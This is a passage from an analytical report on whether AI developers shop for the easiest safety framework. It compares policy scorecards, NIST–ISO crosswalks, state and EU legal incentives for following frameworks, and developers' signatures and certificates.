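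No published framework is the easiest for every purpose, which weakens one version of the worry about shopping. But because the frameworks are only partially ordered, a shopper can usually find one that barely covers the question it has been asked. The vendor with the biased tool, for example, could point to its supplier's safety policy. It is therefore more useful for critics to ask whether the framework a developer cites covers the risk at issue.

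A developer can make its own policy as weak as it likes, while the other three texts are fixed, so none of those three is guaranteed to remain less demanding than that policy.

### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations have compared the companies' policies in detail. METR uses the simplest method, recording whether each of the 12 policies contains each of nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when evaluations take place. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests.

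Even on this short checklist, no framework is clearly the least demanding. Cohere's policy has the fewest elements, with four, but one of them is security for model weights, which METR doesn't find in Naver's policy. Naver's policy has a testing schedule and conditions for halting deployment, which Cohere's lacks. Six policies have all nine elements and look identical on the checklist, because METR records whether a promise exists and not how firm it is.

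The AI-safety organisation SaferAI tried to measure the firmness of companies' frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues score the same 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0% if the policy doesn't mention it and 100% if the policy meets it in full, and "we may" gets a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

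The scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a policy copying the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%. This matters for shopping because the terms companies have published, taken together, are stronger than those any one of them has adopted. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would give 75% and the median is 20%. Board risk committees and internal auditors are long-established practices that most AI companies could adopt. In risk analysis, copying would give only 39%, and better methods may not exist yet. No company reached 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

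The third scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies, not only documents. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. They graded each area, and the institute averaged the grades. In its summary, the institute credits the leading developers with fuller safety frameworks but says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+.

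| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR, 2025) | Score for policy text (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Grade for current harms (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− | D− |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | C |
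| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | F |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | Not scored | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | No policy | Not scored | D− | C− |

The last two columns show a partial order among companies too. Meta does better than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai on safety frameworks but worse on current harms, meaning harm that AI systems already do. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine companies, five are ranked in opposite order in the two columns. Cohere's policy scored lowest in the SaferAI study but is one of the two that mention discrimination.

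### Measuring policies against the EU code

Few published comparisons use the EU code as the benchmark. One, from the Future of Life Institute (2025), compared eight companies against the code's measures on release decisions and on who is responsible for systemic risk. Only five of the eight had a policy to compare.

METR goes further by printing the code's requirements next to the companies' own words. The three policies without capability thresholds would immediately fall short of the requirement for measurable risk levels. Microsoft would have to argue that its policy meets the requirement, because it uses qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible. METR has also drafted a model policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the code and secondarily on existing company policies. The two kinds of document are therefore similar enough to combine,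 although METR warns that its draft may not fully satisfy the code.

These comparisons cover texts from 2025, before companies had written separate documents for regulators. A company whose voluntary policy falls short of the code may now meet the code in one of those documents.

### How far to trust the scores

Scorecards rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only what a policy promises, and that Meta's policy was more explicit about how an attack might unfold. They say the other two scorecards also count research and published test results.

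Weights can also change the ranking within a single scorecard. In the SaferAI study, Microsoft scores 18% overall and xAI 16%. Microsoft scores much higher on treating risks (28% to 5%), while xAI scores much higher on identifying them (22% to 7%). If identification and analysis counted for 40% each and the other two groups for 10% each, xAI would lead by 19% to 13%.

The criteria give more credit for making a promise than for its quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. The criteria also don't check whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the test results its policy had promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly,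 doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. The scoring may also penalise candour, since a company that promises little will rank below one that promises a lot, even if the first company does more.

The scorers have interests of their own. SaferAI's criteria come from a framework that its own staff helped write. SaferAI also contributed to the policy of G42, an Emirati company that finished third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. METR came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so its nine elements describe a kind of document that it helped create. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer choose the weights, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

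Scores also go out of date quickly. METR and SaferAI used the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause. The institute's reviewers saw the newer version and recommended reversing the change.

Scorecards are more useful for tracking one company over time, because the criteria stay the same. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and its scores fell on the affected criteria. Google DeepMind's scores also fell on several criteria, partly because it replaced a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI research with vaguer wording. Stelling and colleagues found no published reasons for these changes, so it is unclear whether the companies had learned something or wanted more leeway.

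### What a crosswalk proves

Standards bodies and consultants usually compare frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that matches each item in one text to items in another. A crosswalk can help a company reuse its paperwork. For example, a risk assessment written for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may also serve as evidence for several NIST outcomes.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists more than a dozen of these tables, most of them supplied by others. Microsoft, which develops AI, provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST says that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that it endorses the other framework or that either text fully covers the other.

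The table hosted by NIST lists at least one counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for each of the 72 NIST outcomes, but the rows that matter in the two cases suggest that a certified company may not have done everything NIST asks. The outcome on whether development or deployment should proceed corresponds to general ISO controls on responsible design, responsible use, intended use and testing, none of which is specifically about a go/no-go decision. The outcome on setting a risk tolerance corresponds to one introductory clause. The outcome on testing for bias corresponds to two controls on assessing impact, which the vendor could meet with a written assessment and no statistical test.

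A crosswalk shows that two texts cover the same topic, but not whether they require the same effort, set the same limit or lead to the same result when a company fails to meet them. It also runs in one direction, so a table that starts from NIST's outcomes can't show an ISO requirement that has no NIST counterpart.

The crosswalks also vary in quality. The ISO/IEC 42001 table uses a late draft of the standard and gives control B.3.2 two different titles. Newer crosswalks are less detailed. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), from INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, matches whole NIST categories to clause headings in the ISO guidance on impact assessment. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) matches an entire NIST function to a list of headings, so all of Govern is in one row.

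Dhiman argues that better tables wouldn't remove the problem, because ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the EU AI Act differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they define risk. The Act classes a hiring tool as high-risk because hiring is on its list, while a company following NIST might measure the same tool and find little risk left. Dhiman proposes that companies keep one shared set of controls and evidence but record the result under each framework separately, so that a favourable internal measurement never overrides the legal classification. He has illustrated the scheme with two worked examples but hasn't yet tested it in companies.

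## Where does following a framework bring a legal benefit?

Dhiman points to differences in legal force between frameworks, which depend on the legal consequences legislators have attached to each one. In some places a company that follows a recognised framework can avoid a penalty, in others it only has to describe how it uses frameworks, and in the EU it gets an easier way to prove that it obeys the law. Companies have the strongest financial reason to shop for a framework where an easy one earns the same protection as a strict one.

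### Ohio's list for cybersecurity

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gave American legislators a model. After a data breach, customers can sue a company for failing to take reasonable precautions. The Act gives the company an affirmative defence. Even if the customers prove their case, the company can defeat the claim by proving that it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

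The act lists the frameworks by name. Any business can use NIST's cybersecurity framework, NIST's more detailed catalogues of security controls, the federal government's FedRAMP rules for cloud services, the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. Hospitals, banks and others that must obey federal security rules can rely on those rules instead. The payment-card industry's standard counts only together with another listed framework. When a publisher revises a framework, a company has a year to conform to the new version.

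A closed list stops a company from relying on a framework that it wrote itself, but the listed frameworks can still differ in how much they require. NIST's cybersecurity framework, like its AI framework, lets users set their own targets, yet following it gives a company the same defence as following a far more prescriptive catalogue. A company can claim the defence without an auditor's certificate, but it may have to convince a court years later that its programme was good enough for its size and for the sensitivity of its data.

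There is little evidence of the defence's effects. It matters only if a breach leads to a lawsuit, and most such lawsuits are dismissed or settled before a court would rule on it, so published decisions are rare. No well-known study has measured whether Ohio companies became more secure, or which of the listed frameworks they picked. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later passed similar laws, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. The passage of these laws doesn't show that the defence prevented breaches.

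### Colorado's act of 2024

Colorado was the first state to apply the idea to AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. It mentions frameworks in two places, with different conditions.

First, the act required a company that used a high-risk system (a "deployer") to have a risk-management programme that was "reasonable considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Another framework qualified only if it was "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's own requirements. The state's attorney general could also designate frameworks.

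The second was an affirmative defence, also open to developers. The company had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and cure it. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" NIST's framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated. Either of the two named frameworks was enough under the duty, but the defence required both. A company with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could have argued that the standard also counted as "another" recognised framework, but that reading would have made the word "and" redundant.

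If the vendor with the biased hiring tool had found the gap between men and women in its own review, corrected it, and proved that it complied with both frameworks, it would have had a complete defence against the attorney general. It could not have used this defence against a rejected applicant who sued under another law, because the act limited the defence to cases brought by the attorney general.

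Colorado's equivalence test set a minimum standard, but apparently only for frameworks other than NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators accepted those two by name, although neither sets a limit on bias. Compliance with the NIST framework is also hard to define, since users choose how many of its 72 outcomes to apply.

No company ever used the defence, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. Legislators first moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). xAI then sued to block the act, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.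 The new act mainly requires companies to notify people about automated decisions and to offer corrections and human review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the requirements that legislators removed, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The working group that drafted the revision had also deleted the references to outside standards, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

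### Texas and the internal review

Texas has the only AI defence of this kind in force among the laws that Future of Privacy Forum surveyed. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly prohibits deliberate harm. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits companies from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove intent. So the vendor with the biased hiring tool would probably not have broken this law, whichever framework it followed.

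A defendant that did break it escapes liability if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with" the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework.

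As the Texas Legislature codified the fourth route, substantial compliance with the NIST profile is only a condition attached to internal review. A company that follows the profile gets nothing from this clause if it never discovers its violation, and it needs no framework if it discovers the violation by testing. Lawyers often describe the route as a reward for following NIST. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, treats substantial compliance as a separate ground for escaping liability, and Future of Privacy Forum describes it in much the same way.

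Following the framework therefore brings less benefit in Texas than the summaries suggest. Feedback can come from almost anybody, so few companies should have to rely on internal review. Everybody is also presumed to have used reasonable care, again without needing a framework. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company cures the violation and documents the cure in that time. The defence itself doesn't require a cure. Read literally, it would let a company discover a violation in an internal review, leave it uncured and still escape liability, though a court might refuse to read it that way.

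Where the fourth route does matter, it gives firms wide latitude in choosing a framework. Texas has no equivalence test, and nobody is responsible for deciding which frameworks count as recognised. The phrase "substantially complies" also fits the NIST profile poorly, because the profile consists of suggested actions from which each organisation selects. This arrangement is close to the flat reward that, in the model of competing labels, leads every firm to choose the easiest label.

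But the benefit is small for a large developer. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The attorney general enforces the act. If a court finds that a state-licensed company violated it and the attorney general recommends further enforcement, the licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the company's licence and add a penalty of up to $100,000.

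### California and New York ask for a description

California's SB 53 gives no general protection for following a framework. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature found that developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough.

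The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The summary from the office of the Governor of California (2025) uses stronger wording, describing a framework that shows how the company "has incorporated" such standards. A developer can probably meet the statutory wording with a sentence like OpenAI's statement that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework inform its approach. The law names no standards and doesn't require a developer to explain why it left one out.

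Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks the framework it publishes. The act also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. That rule addresses the harm in standard shopping more directly than any of the defences, because it can cover statements that are true but misleading. If a developer answered a question about biological weapons by citing a certificate that covers only its office assistant, the attorney general could argue that the reply was misleading. The developer would answer that the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition also covers only catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't apply to a similar reply about hiring bias.

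California does accept substitutes for one duty, the reporting of critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's. A developer must declare to the office that it intends to use one. It then complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and failing to meet the federal ones counts as a violation of SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

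This is substituted compliance with a floor, and the timing of the choice also limits shopping. In Ohio, Texas and the abandoned Colorado act, a company could wait until somebody accused it and then cite whichever framework best fitted its past conduct. In California, it chooses before the incident. In the earlier example of four equally strict frameworks, choosing beforehand was enough on its own to raise a listener's confidence from 63% to 82%. A developer can withdraw its declaration, but it can't apply a new choice retroactively.

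New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. The text on the New York State Senate website requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same incorporation of standards. The words "in detail" may matter, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the office used that power to demand specifics, a developer could no longer meet the requirement with one vague sentence. The office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

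Legislators softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. Enforcement begins in January 2027. Another bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456*, would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, but it was still in committee in June 2026.

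SB 53 and the RAISE Act both depend on what officials do with the descriptions they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, treats the required level of detail as one of the choices that will shape the California law for years. It supports the law's approach, in which companies design their own practices and government bodies verify their claims, but argues that California still has to strengthen the evaluators and assessors who would verify them.

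### Montana's infrastructure rule

Montana requires a risk-management policy for AI systems that wholly or partly control critical infrastructure, such as a water plant, but offers no defence or presumption for having one. Under the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must write a reasonable policy that "considers guidance and standards" in the latest NIST framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. The statute gives the ISO standard's number as 4200, apparently a mistake for 42001.

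An operator can consider a framework and reject most of it, provided that the resulting policy is reasonable. It also doesn't have to write the policy until "after deploying the system", when the AI may already be running the plant. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill had a stronger requirement, that operators be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators deleted that requirement and kept the policy.

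### Bills that would extend the benefit

The Future of Privacy Forum's survey also covers bills that were pending in early 2026. Some may have lapsed, since several of the legislatures considering them have adjourned, but they show how legislators were adapting the earlier models.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product-liability lawsuits, which are potentially far more expensive than the fines in Texas. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices, and send the attorney general a data sheet on its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A deployer would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards. Washington's HB 2157 would go further by presuming that a company meets the statute if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A company can satisfy ISO/IEC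 42001 by having a manager accept a risk, so this presumption could let the company's judgment replace the legislature's.

New York's S 1169 would require a risk-management programme that conforms to the NIST framework or to a standard that the attorney general designates. Most of the other bills don't specify who decides whether a framework qualifies. If an official decides, a company couldn't rely on an obscure framework and hope that a court would recognise it. The official could also drop a framework after a weak revision, which matters while NIST is rewriting its own. But companies would lobby the official, and under S 1169 the attorney general couldn't drop NIST's framework because the bill names it.

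### What signing the EU code is worth

Signing the EU code changes how a provider can prove that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but not the duties themselves. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as adequate for this purpose.

According to the European Commission's guidance on signing, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office will concentrate on whether they are following it. The Commission also promises them increased trust. Under the Act, it must take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine. A provider may join or withdraw at any time.

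A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the legal benefit only "in that respect". If it signs the Safety and Security chapter but refuses the Copyright chapter, it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's copyright duties. Under the Texas clause, by contrast, substantial compliance with any recognised framework brings the same legal benefit.

A provider that doesn't sign the code must show other adequate means of compliance and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which is a point-by-point comparison of the provider's practices with the measures in the code. So a non-signatory that prefers ISO/IEC 42001 may still have to explain, measure by measure, how its practices achieve what the code would have required. The gap analysis is only an example, however, and a provider may make its case differently.

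The Commission also expects non-signatories to receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. No rule requires this, and it is too early to tell how large the difference will be. A company with a strong compliance department might prefer answering extra questions to making a public commitment.

This matters more now that the Commission can enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine providers for refusing a request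 for information.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which give it ways to check what providers say about themselves.

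### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't carry the same weight

Neither the code nor ISO/IEC 42001 has the legal effect of a harmonised standard. For a harmonised standard, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one in support of a particular EU law. Their committees draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, authorities must presume that a company that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still show that the company falls short, but the burden of proof is on them.

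ISO/IEC 42001 didn't go through that procedure. ISO and IEC wrote it for organisations worldwide, not at the Commission's request to support the AI Act. European bodies could adopt the text, but a reference to it would still have to appear in the *Official Journal* before following it gave an organisation the presumption of conformity.

The content of ISO/IEC 42001 is a further obstacle. The Act requires each high-risk system to have specific properties, such as adequate accuracy, logging and human oversight, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for procedures and sets no test for any of those properties. Even if the Commission published a reference to it, the presumption would cover only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. A certificate can still be useful as evidence, because a company with working procedures can more easily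 produce the records that the Act requires.

Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models can rely on the code until harmonised standards exist. They could then follow the standards instead, which would give them a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity. The European committees have been slow to produce standards, and this was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The delay gives companies more time to cite other frameworks, but following those frameworks gives them no presumption of conformity.

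| Law | What a company can follow | What it gains | Does it have to name its choice in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A closed list of security frameworks | A defence to lawsuits over data breaches | No |
| Colorado (2024, never in force) | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or a designated framework | A defence against the attorney general, if it cured the violation | No |
| Texas (2026) | NIST's generative AI profile or any recognised framework | A defence, if it found the violation by internal review | No |
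| California and New York, general duties | Any standards, or arguably none | Nothing | Yes, in its published framework |
| California, incident reporting | A designated federal rule at least as strict | Compliance with the state's reporting rules | Yes |
| Montana (2025) | NIST, ISO or any recognised framework, which it must consider | Nothing | No |
| EU code | Each chapter separately | An easier way to prove compliance with the matching duties | Yes, by signing |
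| EU harmonised standards | Standards cited in the *Official Journal* | A presumption of conformity | Yes, in its compliance documents |

### What courts make of voluntary standards

A person harmed by an AI system may sue for negligence even where no statute mentions a framework. The court must then decide whether the company took reasonable care, and American courts commonly consider the industry's own standards. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a South Carolina court that called such evidence "often highly probative" and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as relevant but not conclusive.

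In the South Carolina case *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a child was hurt on playground equipment. The school district objected to the family's evidence of national playground-safety guidelines because it had never adopted them, but the appeal court ruled that the jury should have heard that evidence. This limits what an AI developer can gain by shopping for a framework, because an injured person's lawyer can bring in a stricter one and ask why the developer ignored it. If a developer chose ISO/IEC 42001 and declined the EU code, a lawyer could still show the code to an American jury as an example of what careful developers do.

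Meeting the usual standard doesn't guarantee that a defendant will win either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs liable, because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. An AI developer could lose on the same ground if every framework in use had a gap that a sensible company would have noticed.

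Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove carelessness, and the question is instead whether the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning. Most states let the jury hear about industry standards in these cases, but a minority do not. Pennsylvania's courts, for example, excluded a manufacturer's evidence of compliance in *Sullivan v. Werner*, a case about a mobile scaffold. In a state like that, the jury might never see a certificate.

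Compliance also helps a defendant show good faith when a court considers punitive damages. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three cases in which compliance wasn't enough. One manufacturer followed industry standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons. Another knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone, and a third knowingly endangered people.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that courts already use the NIST framework to define reasonable care, but the decisions it cites on industry standards concern older products and activities, and none applies an AI framework. It is plausible that courts will use the framework this way, since judges have used industry standards to define reasonable care for decades. Nobody yet knows how much weight a jury would give to a framework that lets the defendant set its own risk tolerance.

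The records a framework calls for could also be used against the company. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for an organisation to record the risk that remains after precautions. In the weapons case, the manager's signature accepting that risk would satisfy an ISO auditor, but in a lawsuit it would be evidence that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

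## Have AI developers chosen the easier framework?

The largest developers gain little legally from following an easy framework, so any shopping they do is more likely to serve their reputation or save them work. Their record is mixed. Most leading Western developers signed the whole EU code, the most demanding public framework open to them, and several also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But Meta refused to sign the code, xAI signed only one chapter, and OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the code in place of the state's own requirements.

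### Who signed the EU code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent were not on the list.

The list was longer at first. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list doesn't show who left or why, but it still includes every large company that Kroet named as a full signatory.

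A company looking for the easiest framework would not have signed the code, because the AI Office expects far more of signatories than an ISO auditor would. But the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign, and the code is the easiest way to prove that they comply. Google signed, although Kent Walker, its parent company's president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". The signatures suggest that a binding law can push companies towards a strict framework, but they are weak evidence of what the same companies would choose without such a law.

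Signing also carried little risk for the first year, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. As enforcement approached, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

Meta said that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It avoided a more demanding framework that covered its models, which is one sign of standard shopping. But a shopper would also offer an easier credential in its place, and Meta justified its decision by criticizing European regulation, without claiming that another framework was just as good.

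The absence of the Chinese developers is weaker evidence. They may do little business in the EU, or may not want to send unredacted documents to a foreign regulator. The second motive would be avoidance, but it would count as standard shopping only if they then cited something easier as proof of good practice.

The EU's separate code on transparency, which covers the marking of AI-generated content, is an easier option and has attracted more signatures. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is about eight times as many as have signed the general-purpose code. Far more organisations publish AI-generated content than develop general-purpose models, so far more can use the transparency code, which probably explains most of the difference.

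The newest option is a White House pledge, which executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026. It has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the EU code, so the pledge added to their commitments. Either company would be standard shopping if it left the code and kept citing the pledge.

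### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

CEPA reported in mid-2026 that Amazon's cloud division (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. All six also signed the whole EU code. If developers treated the certificate as a substitute for the code, we would expect at least some certified companies not to have signed the code.

| Company | What it says the certificate or management system covers | Certifier, where known |
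|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four cloud services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | – |
| IBM | Its Granite models | – |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models | – |

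The certificates differ widely in scope. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the consumer Gemini app alongside its business services, while Microsoft announced certification for two business products. AWS was certified in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. IBM described itself as the first major developer of open-source models to earn the certificate.

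OpenAI's claim is the hardest to verify. In *Security & privacy*, OpenAI writes that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, and it displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but it doesn't name a certifier. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which audits cover which products, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not this one. OpenAI may have updated these pages at different times, and CEPA counts it among the certified companies. A customer who needs to know should ask for the certificate.

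Mistral may have done the reverse, taking on the strict framework without the easier credential. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* lists only security and privacy credentials, but the question is about security, so Mistral could still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Companies come closer to standard shopping in how they describe their certificates than in choosing to get them. Anthropic (2025) hoped that its certificate would give the public further assurance of "our strong commitment to AI safety". Microsoft wrote that certification shows that its models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party". The auditors examined the procedures for managing the models, but a reader could easily conclude that they had tested the models themselves. Google Cloud is more careful and tells customers that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

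These are marketing claims to business customers, and none of them is about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic also mentioned its more demanding Responsible Scaling Policy in the same announcement, so readers could find it.

### xAI's single chapter

xAI signed only the most demanding of the three chapters, the opposite of what a company choosing chapters to save effort would be expected to do.

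The EU code's lighter chapters, on transparency and copyright, may not be easier for xAI to sign. For a developer that trains on large amounts of web material and expects lawsuits over it, a public promise about copyright could be a greater burden than another round of safety tests. Not signing the copyright chapter didn't free xAI from the EU AI Act's copyright rules. Still, xAI can say that it signed the code's safety chapter, and few readers will ask about the other two.

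The signature has changed xAI's own policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, covers the code's four main risks and cites the code in its footnotes. xAI promises to carry out a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year, and to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin of safety.

The new policy is broader but harder for outsiders to check. It replaces the numerical limits of August 2025 with references to "risk tiers" and to benchmarks that xAI uses or may use for weapons and loss of control, and it states no limit. xAI has to give the AI Office its criteria, so the regulator may see numbers that the public can't. Adopting the code can therefore make a policy less informative to everyone except the regulator. Comparing only how strict the two texts are would not reveal this drawback.

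xAI is vague about other frameworks too. It writes that it "references standards such as" the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The December 2025 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), added practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A company can make this kind of claim at almost no cost. xAI is more precise about information security, where it names a particular revision of a NIST security standard and says outside evaluations support it.

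Among the other self-written policies, the clearest cases of loosening are the competitor clauses and Anthropic's decision to give up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Both fit the prediction that a company will ease its own standard when it becomes burdensome, but they also fit Anthropic's collective-action argument.

### Who picks the auditor

A developer could look for a lenient certifier, and some firms offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification that nobody supervises. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* advertises certification, although the audit firm isn't accredited for the standard. The firm says so prominently on the page, but a customer who sees only the certificate might not know.

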